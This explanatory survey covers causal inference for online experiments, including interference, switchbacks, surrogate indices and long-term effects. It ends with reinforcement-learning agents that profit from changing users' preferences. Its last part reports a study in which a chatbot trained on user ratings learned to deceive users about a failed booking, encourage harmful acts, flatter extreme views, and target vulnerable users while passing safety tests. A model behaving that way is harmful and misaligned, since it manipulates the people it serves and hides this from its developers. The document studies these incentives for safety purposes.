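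Two simulations tested the method under conditions that changed over time, one of a hospital emergency department and the other of ride-sharing based on New York taxi data. With a well-chosen k, the method had substantially lower bias and variance than standard off-policy estimators and a recent method that alternates the whole system between policies.

### Randomising larger groups

Companies can also reduce interference by giving the same treatment to participants who compete with each other. Wang describes eBay's plan for testing price guidance, which warns sellers when their price is too high. If eBay randomised individual sellers, buyers might move from the control sellers to the cheaper treated ones, and the test would show a gain even if total sales stayed the same. Control sellers might also copy the lower prices. eBay therefore randomised about 10,000 narrow categories of goods,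 since people who want a phone rarely buy shoes instead.

The disadvantage is that categories differ much more than sellers do. DVDs and Blu-ray discs sold nearly twice as many items as the next category, so whichever group they were in would look better. To correct for this, Wang used each category's earlier sales to predict its sales during the test. In simulated comparisons without any treatment, this cut the noise by more than a factor of ten.

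Holtz and Aral studied the same trade-off in simulated bookings of 8,855 Airbnb listings around Miami. They treated two listings as likely substitutes if both were within a mile of each other, had the same room type, and differed by at most one in the number of guests. They grouped the listings into 169 clusters and randomised the clusters in matched pairs. This reduced the bias by up to 62 per cent but raised the typical total error by up to 75 per cent. For some tests, randomising individual listings would therefore have given a more accurate estimate, despite the bias.

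### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment applies one policy to the whole system for a block of time, then chooses a policy for the next block. All customers in a block get the same treatment, so they do not compete with a control group. But each block starts in the state left by the previous one, and this carryover biases the comparison.

Suppose the owner of the rental home tosses a coin at the start of each block to decide whether to show the offer throughout it. Suppose also that outside conditions, such as holidays and local events, raise or lower bookings by 0.03 per step and change only every 500 steps. For an experiment of 10,000 steps:

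| Steps per block | Number of blocks | Average estimate (true gain 0.0392) | Typical error from outside conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0451 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0421 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0398 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.0393 | 0.013 |

Random variation in individual bookings adds a further error of 0.005 to 0.008 in every row. Longer blocks reduce the bias because the effect of the previous block has time to fade, but they increase the noise because, with fewer blocks, one policy may get more of the good periods by chance.

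The owner can also leave out the first few steps of each block, called the burn-in. With blocks of ten steps, leaving out the first two changes the average estimate from 0.0421 to 0.0394. This removes most of the bias but discards a fifth of the data, and the owner needs to know how long carryover lasts.

One way to detect carryover is to compare blocks that have the same policy but come after blocks with different policies. At the first step of a block with the offer, the home gets an average of 0.233 bookings if the previous block had no offer and 0.206 if it did. By the second step, the gap has shrunk from 0.027 to 0.004. But in an experiment with 1,000 blocks of ten steps, the typical chance error in the first gap is 0.037. The owner would probably find no significant carryover, although there is enough to make the estimate 7 per cent too high. This test needs far more data than the owner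 has, or a system with stronger carryover.

An assumption about how carryover ends or fades can replace part of that test. According to Johari and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Bojinov and colleagues (2023) derive the best designs when carryover has a limited duration, while Hu and Wager (2022) allow it to continue indefinitely, provided it fades, and study burn-in and other corrections for bias.

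Chance differences between periods are easier to deal with. If four of the 20 longest blocks fall on holidays, there is a one-in-eight chance that independent coin tosses give all four the same policy. The owner can draw another schedule before the experiment starts whenever this happens, a procedure called rerandomisation. Any significance test must then compare the result only with those from schedules the owner would have accepted. Rerandomisation can balance holidays between the policies, but it doesn't address carryover.

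Ride-hailing companies use switchbacks because all customers in a city share the same drivers. Four of the Didi experiments described earlier were switchbacks, with 672 half-hour blocks per city. Each half hour began with the drivers where the other policy had left them, so a simple comparison of half hours would have missed much of the indirect effect. Luo and colleagues therefore also modelled how each policy changed the next state.

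### When the naive test still leads to the right decision

Companies often run a test only to decide whether to launch a change, and a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) examines this in a model of a platform with a limited number of listings. Its main positive result is that an ordinary significance test based on the difference in means controls the false positive rate for sign-consistent treatments, which change the chance of a booking in the same direction however many listings are available.

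In the rental home example, the offer can raise but never lower the chance of a booking when the home is free. If it has no effect on total bookings, it must therefore have no effect on customers, so there is no interference and the difference in means is zero on average. If the offer does work, both the true gain and the difference in means are positive.

Correcting the bias can even lead to worse decisions. In the table for the truncated policy gradient, the difference in means is 8 times its chance error after 10,000 steps, the estimate with k = 3 is less than 4 times its error, and the estimate with k = 100 is smaller than its error. An owner who used k = 100 would often fail to notice that the offer works. *When Does Interference Matter?* warns that a platform may be worse off with a debiased estimator.

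The argument depends on the treatment being sign-consistent. Suppose an owner has two homes, each occupied home becomes free with probability 0.2 per step, and at most one home changes state at a time. A new web page changes the chance of a booking as follows:

| | Both homes free | One home free |
|---|---|---|
| Old page | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| New page | 0.4000 | 0.2286 |

Using either page all the time brings 0.207 bookings per step, so the true effect is zero. In a coin-toss test, both homes are free 25.6 per cent of the time and exactly one is free 44.8 per cent of the time. The difference in means is therefore 0.256 × 0.1000 − 0.448 × 0.0714 = −0.0064. After a million steps, the chance error is about 0.0008, so the owner would almost certainly conclude that the new page reduces bookings.

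A pricing experiment can favor the price that brings in less revenue. Suppose 100 customers book homes on a platform at a price of 10. The platform lowers the price to 9 for half of the homes, and the cheaper homes get 60 bookings while the others get 42. The cheaper homes earn 540 and the others 420, so the lower price seems better. But most of the cheaper homes' extra bookings would otherwise have gone to the homes that kept the old price. If a price of 9 everywhere brings 104 bookings, total revenue falls from 1,000 to 936.

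Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Price Experimentation*, work out when such reversals occur, based on how strongly demand responds to prices. They also show that if the experiment gives each price to half of the units, the symmetry between the two groups lets one remove the bias completely.

Even for a sign-consistent treatment, the size of the effect matters if the change costs something. Suppose running the special offer costs the owner the equivalent of 0.05 bookings per step. The difference in means, 0.0625, exceeds that cost, but the true gain is only 0.0392, so the offer isn't worth running. An ordinary test can show that the offer increases bookings, but to decide whether to pay for it, the owner needs an estimate that includes the bookings lost later.

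## Effects that appear after the experiment has ended

In the rental home, almost all of the offer's later effects appear within a few steps, so even a short experiment records them. Other effects take months to appear. Website users may gradually learn to ignore advertisements, and subscribers who dislike a change may not cancel until their next renewal. Most A/B tests last days or weeks, so analysts have to predict these effects from what they can measure before the test ends.

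What experimenters need to predict depends on whether the treatment ends with the experiment. A training course lasts a few weeks but may raise earnings for years, so they need to know how long the effects of a past treatment last. A new recommendation algorithm, once launched, keeps affecting users every day, so they also need to know how further treatment affects people who have already had months of it. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) calls an intervention that continues beyond the experiment a long-term treatment.

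### A constructed example: advertising and goodwill

The following example is constructed, and its numbers don't come from any real product. A company considers showing its users more advertisements. Each treated period adds 1 to the income from a user and lowers the user's goodwill by 0.2 from the next period on. Lost goodwill recovers by a tenth each period, and while it is missing, each unit of it costs the company 1 per period. If the treatment continues, income changes as follows:

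| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in income | +1.00 | +0.80 | +0.62 | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.73 | −1.00 |

A two-period test shows an average gain of 0.90. From the eighth period on, the company earns less than it would have without the treatment, and after 17 periods the losses exceed the earlier gains.

The direct effect of one treated period is +1. Its indirect effect is the discounted sum of the losses that follow:

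−0.2γ × [1 + 0.9γ + (0.9γ)² + …] = −0.2γ/(1 − 0.9γ)

This is −0.947 with γ = 0.9 and −1.817 with γ = 0.99. The effects of different periods add up, so every treated period has the same net effect. If we multiply returns by 1 − γ, which turns a discounted sum into a weighted average per period, permanent treatment changes this average by 1 − 0.947 = +0.05 with γ = 0.9 and by 1 − 1.817 = −0.82 with γ = 0.99. The sign changes where 0.2γ = 1 − 0.9γ, at γ ≈ 0.909. A company that uses γ = 0.9 only for convenience would therefore launch a change that eventually lowers its reward by 1 per period.

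### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have long used surrogates to avoid waiting for a final outcome. In AIDS trials, for example, they can measure the amount of virus in the blood well before they can compare death rates. A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so in 2019 Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, describe the method in two steps:

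1. In historical data that include the long-term outcome, fit a model that predicts this outcome from the surrogates and from people's other characteristics.
2. In the experiment, use the model to predict each person's long-term outcome from the surrogates, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

The historical data need not include the new treatment, so the method is useful for testing treatments that nobody has tried before. It assumes that the relationship between the surrogates and the long-term outcome is the same in both datasets, and that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates.

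Suppose the company measures goodwill at the end of a two-period test and finds that it has fallen by 0.38. With γ = 0.99, historical data on untreated users would show that a unit of goodwill is worth 1/(1 − 0.891) = 9.17 in discounted income from then on. The estimate combines the income observed during the test with the predicted loss afterwards:

0.01 × [1 + 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.99² × 0.38 × 9.17] = −0.016

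Permanent treatment is worth −0.82, about fifty times the estimate. The arithmetic behind the estimate is correct, and the lasting harm acts entirely through goodwill. But nobody in the historical data received the extra advertisements, so the fitted model predicts what happens to users with damaged goodwill after the advertisements stop.

Tran and colleagues show that this happens in general. After the analyst measures the surrogates, a continuing treatment can still change how the state develops and what outcome each state produces. The surrogate index leaves out both changes. It estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the surrogates are measured, and in the example that estimate is exactly right:

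| Treated periods before stopping | Effect with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.016 |
| 12 | −0.093 |
| 100 | −0.518 |
| Never stops | −0.817 |

Measuring goodwill later narrows the gap but requires a longer experiment. The error can easily change a decision. If the extra advertisements also saved the company 0.1 per period in other costs, a manager who thought the effect of a launch was −0.016 would expect to gain 0.08 per period, but the company would lose 0.72 per period.

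Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. They describe the surrogate index as an estimate of carryover, which equals the effect of a continuing treatment only if treatment in later periods makes no further difference.

### Bias even when the treatment stops

The surrogate index can also be wrong about a short treatment. Battocchi and colleagues consider companies that repeatedly invest in their customers, for instance through marketing, and invest more in those who already spend more. Suppose an investment raises a customer's spending by 1 this month and by 0.5 next month, so its true effect over two months is 1.5. In the historical data, each extra unit of spending led the company to invest another 0.4 the following month, which raised that month's spending by a further 0.4. A model fitted to these data predicts that each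 unit of spending now will bring 1.9 over two months, so it estimates the effect of a new investment as 1.9. This estimate is 0.4 too high because it includes the effect of the later investment that usually followed.

To correct this, Battocchi and colleagues estimate the later investments' contribution and subtract it from the historical outcomes before fitting the index. The new index predicts 1.5. It gives the effect of one treatment with none after it, so it doesn't solve the problem of the continuing advertisements.

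Another bias arises when something unrecorded affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, use the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Estimates from historical data then overstate how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention.

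In extreme cases, the predicted effect even has the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a new feature leads half of the subscribers, who would never cancel, to watch two more hours a week. The other half watch half an hour less, and their cancellation rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Average viewing goes up by 0.75 hours, so the index predicts better retention, but cancellations across all subscribers rise by 2.5 percentage points. This happens even though the feature affects cancellations only through viewing.

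A company that has run many experiments can use them to reduce this bias. Analysts can compare past treatments that raised viewing with treatments that didn't, rather than comparing heavy viewers with light viewers, and see which treatments improved retention. Random assignment ensures that free time doesn't differ systematically between the groups in each experiment.

Small experiments can still produce bias, because a group may by chance contain many people with a lot of free time, which makes both its viewing and its retention look high. Adding more small experiments doesn't remove this bias. Bibaut and colleagues divide the people in each group into several parts and measure viewing in one part and retention in another, so that the chance errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Their method also needs the effect of viewing on retention to be similar for everyone who responds to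 a treatment. That effect differs between the two kinds of subscriber in the example, so analysts would have to measure viewing separately for each kind.

### Projecting forward from single steps

For continuing treatments, Tran and colleagues do without historical data and treat the experiment as an off-policy evaluation problem. As in fitted Q evaluation, an analyst can use single recorded steps to learn Q for a policy that always treats and for a policy that never does. The effect of a permanent launch is then

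(1 − γ) × average of [Q_always(s, treatment) − Q_never(s, control)]

over the states s in which people start. No one in the experiment has to receive the treatment for long, because single steps are enough.

In the goodwill example, the two-period test shows that goodwill falls from 0 to −0.2 and then to −0.38. If the relationship is linear, the analyst can infer that treatment costs 0.2 of goodwill and that 0.9 of any earlier loss remains. For a user with goodwill g who always gets the extra advertisements, the Bellman equation is

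Q(g) = 1 + g + 0.99 Q(0.9g − 0.2)

Its solution is Q(g) = −81.7 + 9.17g. Without treatment, a user who starts with goodwill 0 stays at 0 and has a value of 0, so the effect of a launch is 0.01 × (−81.7) = −0.82, which is the correct value.

Apart from random assignment, the method needs three conditions:

- The recorded state has the Markov property.
- The data include both treated and untreated people in every relevant state. A test on new customers alone would not do for a change that will affect everyone.
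- The difference between treated and untreated people continues to develop as it did in the experiment. Outcomes may rise or fall for other reasons, provided this affects both groups equally.

When the state has many dimensions, Tran and colleagues estimate Q with machine learning and correct it with the doubly robust method described earlier.

Tran and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. One imitates a streaming service. The state is how long a subscriber has stayed, and revenue rises with it at a decreasing rate. The treatment raises both current revenue and the length of stay. They compared treatments lasting 1, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 120 periods, the last long enough to count as permanent. With two periods of data, the projection matched the true effect across these durations.

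A surrogate index based on the state in the second period gave the same estimate for every treatment duration, because that state reflects only one treated period. Measuring the surrogates throughout the treatment removed the error but required an experiment as long as the treatment.

The other simulation models patients with sepsis, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. Mechanical ventilation alone had almost no effect, however long it lasted, but ventilation with antibiotics had a large effect that grew with duration. The projections mostly centred on the true effects but were less accurate for short treatments. To simplify the calculation, Tran and colleagues represent a treatment of T periods as one that a patient receives in each period with probability 1 − γᵀ. This gives the right discounted amount of treatment over time but spreads it over the whole future. The timing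 makes no difference in the goodwill example, because every treated period has the same net effect, but early treatment may matter more for a sick patient.

Both simulators are Markov decision processes, which favours a method that assumes one. Tran and colleagues checked what happens when the state omits an important variable. The more the outcome depended on that variable, the more their method underestimated the treatment effect. The fitted model could no longer predict how individuals would change, so it predicted that everyone would move towards the average.

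### States that the experiment never reaches

In the goodwill example, a new user's goodwill is −0.38 after two treated periods and approaches −2 if the treatment continues. If all users start with the same goodwill, a two-period experiment has no data on users between those levels. The projection was right only because the effects happened to follow the same straight line throughout that range. If users left for good once their goodwill fell below −1, the data from the first two periods would be the same.

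van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, point out that randomisation doesn't solve this problem. It ensures that the data contain both treated and untreated people. But the states that people will reach after months of treatment depend on how they respond to it, and an experimenter can't assign those states at random. If such states are rare in the experiment, a few observations get very large weights and a flexible estimate becomes unstable.

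Analysts can reduce the instability by assuming a simpler form for the process. One common approach assumes that both the rewards and the transitions are linear in a fixed set of features. Van der Laan and colleagues restrict Q instead. The company could, for example, assume that a user's long-term value rises linearly with goodwill, without specifying how goodwill changes. If the restriction is correct, the estimates can be more precise than an unrestricted method's.

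If the assumed form of Q is wrong, the method estimates an approximation to Q that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation, under a weighting that can give less weight to states with little data. The approximation stays close to the truth if the assumed form fits either Q or a second function, which describes how errors in the Bellman equation affect the final answer. If it fits neither, a confidence interval can be valid for the approximation and still exclude the true effect. In the example where users leave when their state falls below −1, fitting a linear Q to the first two periods would not reveal that the linear form is wrong.

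Slow recovery causes a related problem. Even if the relationship is linear throughout, a permanent effect depends strongly on how much of a loss remains from one period to the next, and a short experiment contains little information about that:

| Share of lost goodwill remaining after one period | Goodwill after two treated periods | Value of permanent treatment (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.36 | +0.05 |
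| 0.85 | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.38 | −0.82 |
| 0.95 | −0.39 | −2.33 |

An error of 0.02 in measuring goodwill is enough to make a substantial loss look like a small gain. Surveys or click rates would rarely measure goodwill that precisely, so the company would need more users or a longer test to tell the loss from the gain.

Some variables may not change during the test. Suppose goodwill started to fall only after ten periods of extra advertising. In a two-period test, goodwill would not change and treated users would bring in 1 more than untreated users in each period, so the projection would be a permanent gain of 1. Adding participants would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the later fall in goodwill.

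### Seasonal changes in an online store

The dynamics may also change for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Suppose an experiment runs into the holiday season, and weekly sales per customer rise from 10 to 14 in the control group and from 12 to 16 in the treatment group. A model fitted on the assumption that this rise is normal would project rapid growth for both groups, although the difference between them has stayed at 2.

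In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Estimating Long-term Treatment Effects*, Tang, Duan and colleagues (2022) use this idea to separate the two kinds of change. They assume that each observation is the sum of an underlying state, which follows stable linear dynamics in each group, and a shock that is the same for everyone in a given week. Their algorithm first estimates the dynamics as if there were no shocks, then finds the shocks that best explain the remaining errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method doesn't need to predict future shocks, such as holidays, because they cancel when one group's projected outcome is subtracted from the other's.

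The method depends on the shocks being additive. If the holidays instead doubled sales in both groups, the difference would grow from 2 to 4, and a shared additive shock could not explain the increase.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on four experiments in an online store, with seven treatments altogether. Each experiment lasted 12 weeks. They used the first five weeks to predict the average effect over the last seven, for four measures related to customers' purchases. The table gives the median percentage error across the seven treatments:

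| Method | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Measure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the first five weeks | 134% | 66% | 107% | 38% |
| Projection with stable dynamics | 175% | 48% | 98% | 111% |
| Projection with shared shocks | 65% | 62% | 48% | 68% |

Allowing for shared shocks gave a lower error than each alternative on three of the four measures. The median error was still at least 48 per cent on every measure, and on the fourth the simple average of the first five weeks was more accurate. With only seven treatments, Tang and colleagues could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Some of the error may come from chance variation in the last seven weeks, whose results were treated as the true effect.

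### Novelty in two WeChat experiments

People often respond to a new feature because it is new. This novelty effect breaks the Markov property unless the state records how long each user has had the feature. But if the state does record this, a four-week experiment has no data on the states users reach in their twentieth week.

Huang and colleagues studied two long experiments on the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. Both measured how many days per week each user searched. One experiment, with about 1.3 million users over seven weeks, added shortcuts to recently used mini-programs, which are small apps inside WeChat. The effect rose sharply for two weeks and then stayed roughly level, and WeChat launched the feature. The other experiment, with 3.6 million users over 20 weeks, displayed popular topics in the search box. The effect fluctuated without a clear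 trend for about seven weeks and then declined steadily, and WeChat did not launch the feature.

Huang and colleagues tried to predict the later weeks of each experiment from the earlier ones. They fitted linear models, separately for treated and untreated users, that predict five measures of search activity from their values in previous weeks. They then used the predictions for one week as inputs for the next. This resembles the projection by Q, but it predicts the effect in each future week instead of a discounted total. The comparison below is with the common practice of assuming that the average effect so far will continue:

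| Experiment | Weeks of data | Bias, projection | Bias, constant effect | Mean squared error, projection | Mean squared error, constant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-programs | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Mini-programs | 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| Mini-programs | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Popular topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Popular topics | 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
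| Popular topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The projection had less bias in all six comparisons. In the mini-program experiment, it predicted from two weeks of data that the effect in week seven would be 1.347, and the actual effect was 1.278. It also predicted the decline in the popular-topics experiment. But its mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, was higher in five of the six comparisons. Errors in the predictions for early weeks carry over into later ones, so predictions further ahead are noisier.

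Huang and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff for less bias, but whether it is depends on the decision. A method that always predicts no change is little help to a team that wants to know if an effect is growing or fading. For a single best guess of an effect's size, the simpler method was usually more accurate in these experiments. The popular-topics results in the table also start from eight weeks of data, about when the decline began, and many companies would have ended the test before then.

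### Measuring slow changes directly

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by running a few experiments for a long time. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group, whose members see none of the changes the company tests on other users. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined long-term effect of many changes, after users have had time to adjust their behaviour, but it doesn't show which changes caused the difference.

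Google's search advertising team wanted to know how particular changes affect users' willingness to click on ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a long A/B test was not enough. During the test, the groups behave differently both because they are seeing different ads and because they have learned different habits. The effect of learning is often much smaller than the immediate effect, so a seasonal change in the immediate effect can hide it. The team found it practically impossible to correct for these seasonal changes with a statistical model, so it redesigned the experiment.

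It solved this by adding a post-period, in which both groups see the same advertisements again. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from their earlier experience. In the goodwill example, the difference would be −1.76 in the first period after 20 periods of treatment. The immediate gain of 1, which partly hides the damage during the test, would be gone. The company would have to measure the difference quickly, because goodwill recovers after the treatment ends. Averaged over ten periods after the treatment, the difference would be only −1.14.

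A post-period alone gives no results until the treatment ends, often after several months. The team therefore added a second experiment that shows the new advertisements each day to a different random group, drawn from a large pool of people who otherwise see the old ones. That day's group and the long-term treatment group see the same advertisements, so a difference in clicks reflects only the long-term group's earlier experience. In the example, this comparison would show the fall in goodwill as −0.20 in the second period, −0.38 in the third, and eventually −2.

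When Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the advertising system in this way, users' willingness to click approached a new level each time, along roughly exponential curves with the same learning rate. Goodwill in the example follows a curve of the same shape. A short experiment can't measure the recovery rate well, but the rate can be taken from earlier long experiments. If those show that a tenth of any loss recovers each period, the −0.38 after two treated periods is enough to predict the final level, since −0.38/(1 − 0.9²) = −2.

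Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that this learning depends on the quality of the advertisements users have previously seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they link to. People who see better advertisements become more willing to click, while people who see worse ones learn to ignore them. Models based on quality predicted the long-term response to many changes to the selection of advertisements Google shows, but the response to changes in page design was much harder to predict. The team had very few observations for these models because each one came from a study in which the treatment usually lasted about three months.

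The designs identify users by cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. People who delete their cookies drop out, so the results might reflect some peculiarity of long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that the quality of advertisements should not predict such a flaw. They also checked that stronger treatments had larger effects. They acknowledge that randomising users can't show how advertisers will respond to a change.

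Google used the results in 2011 to change the auction that decides which advertisements appear, so that it accounted for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also used them to cut the number of advertisements on mobile phones, where users' learned response was strong, by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this cut was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test could have favored showing more advertisements, because that can raise income before users learn to ignore them.

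## Policies that earn reward by changing people's behaviour or preferences

Google's advertising team measured how ads change users' willingness to click so that it could account for this effect. An agent that learns from long-term reward can find and exploit such effects by itself. If people's tastes affect the reward, those tastes are part of the state, so an action that makes people easier to satisfy has a positive indirect effect, which the discounted sum includes like any other.

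### A recommender with two tastes

In another constructed example, a news app shows a user one item per step and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user starts with broad tastes and clicks on a serious news story with probability 0.4. The app can show celebrity gossip instead. A user with broad tastes clicks on gossip with probability only 0.2, but each gossip item has a 0.25 chance of turning the user into a gossip fan, who clicks on gossip with probability 0.8 and never changes back.

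With γ = 0.9, a gossip fan is worth 0.8/0.1 = 8 to the app. A user with broad tastes who sees only news is worth 4. If the app shows gossip from the start, the value V satisfies

V = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 8 + 0.75V),

which gives V = 6.15. Compared with a news story, one gossip item has a direct effect of −0.2. Its indirect effect is 0.9 × 0.25 × (8 − 4) = +0.9 if the app goes back to news for users who haven't changed. Gossip is the better choice for any γ above 2/3. With γ = 0, the app compares 0.4 with 0.2 and shows news, so it has no reason to change anyone's tastes.

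The calculation doesn't depend on the item being gossip. Suppose the app teaches the piano. Beginners complete exercises in reading music with probability 0.2 and familiar tunes with probability 0.4, because they find the exercises duller. Each exercise has a 0.25 chance of getting a beginner to enjoy reading music, after which the probability of completing an exercise is 0.8. The numbers are the same as in the gossip example, so the optimal policy is to assign exercises, and most people would approve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with another example, where attaching a different story to the same mathematics can make objectionable influence seem desirable.

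### What it means to have an incentive to control something

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams that mark which variable is the agent's decision and which make up the utility it maximises. To test for an incentive to control a variable X, we keep the agent's optimal decision but give X the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the expected utility for every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X.

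In the news app with γ = 0.9, the optimal decision for a user with broad tastes is to show gossip. If we keep the gossip item but leave the user's tastes as they would have been after a news story, the return falls from 6.15 to 0.2 + 0.9 × 6.15 = 5.74. The app therefore has an incentive to control the user's tastes. With γ = 0, the return stays the same, so there is no incentive. In mediation analysis, the effect that the definition requires is called a natural indirect effect through X.

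Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path makes an incentive possible, but whether one exists depends on the probabilities and utilities. In their recommender example, one path runs from the posts the system shows, through users' later opinions, to clicks. No such path runs through users' original opinions, because the system can't change the past. They suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's opinions, which removes the path through later opinions.

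An agent can change a variable without having an incentive to control it. For example, a news app with γ = 0 may still change its readers' tastes as a side effect. But if no path leads from the agent's action through the variable to its reward, the agent can't be changing the variable on purpose, at least under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

### When learners with γ = 0 still act for the future

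Setting γ to 0 removes later rewards from the objective, but the training process may still select policies that increase them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as when a recommender changes who uses it or what its users like.

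In the game, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own updates still used γ = 0. Learners that had been cooperating scored well because their earlier choices raised their current rewards, so the procedure copied them.

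Q-learning with γ = 0 can fail even without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its state left out its own previous action, which determines part of the reward, just as the state in the rental home example left out the repainting. During a long spell of cooperation, cooperating mostly earns 0, and during a long spell of defection, defecting mostly earns −0.5. The estimated values of the two actions can therefore stay close together, even though defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step.

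They also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in the topics they are shown, and visit more often if they like those topics. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training increased this change only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. The simulation assumes that interests change, so the informative result is that population-based training increased the change.

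One proposed remedy moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives the benefits of its actions. In most settings, this brought cooperation in the game close to the level seen without population-based training. It did not work well in the recommender.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

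| Conversation | Length | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | 2 | No mention of the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act | 2 | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the bad consequences |
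| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

In the conversations of length 1, the model exploits a fault in the immediate reward. There is no later reward, so a shorter horizon would change nothing. The conversations about harmful acts are closest to the gossip example, because the model's advice changes what the user does, which affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

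The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on harmful acts, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to recognise them and reply harmfully to them while treating everyone else normally, so an average over all users would hardly show the harm. These users may have been easier to recognise than they would be in practice, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

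The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

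### The costs of a shorter horizon

A shorter horizon removes some incentives. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings gains from converting him if its horizon is longer than two steps. A short horizon also prevents an agent from learning kinds of influence that take more steps than the agent considers.

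Setting γ = 0 can also make an agent ignore reductions in later reward caused by its influence on people. Suppose the news app can put a misleading headline on a story, which raises the chance of a click from 0.4 to 0.6. Each misleading headline also has a 0.25 chance of permanently destroying the user's trust, which lowers the chance of a click on any later story to 0.1. With γ = 0, the app uses misleading headlines. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of future clicks is 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 if the user still trusts the app and the app uses honest headlines, and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 if trust is gone. One misleading headline therefore gains 0.2 immediately but loses an expected 0.9 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.675 later, so the app avoids them.

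Misleading headlines earn more discounted reward than honest news for any γ below 0.727, and gossip earns more than honest news for any γ above 0.667. At least one of them therefore beats honest news at every γ, so no choice of horizon makes honest news the optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, and add that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

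### Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

An agent can ignore only the effects of its actions that pass through people's preferences, rather than everything in the future. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the state, such as political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

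The designer first estimates how the delicate part would develop if the agent took some default action. The agent then evaluates every action as if the delicate part would develop that way. If the default in the news app is a serious news story, the user's tastes would stay broad, so a gossip item scores 0.2 less than a news story at every γ. If the user becomes a gossip fan for some other reason, the app can still respond by showing gossip.

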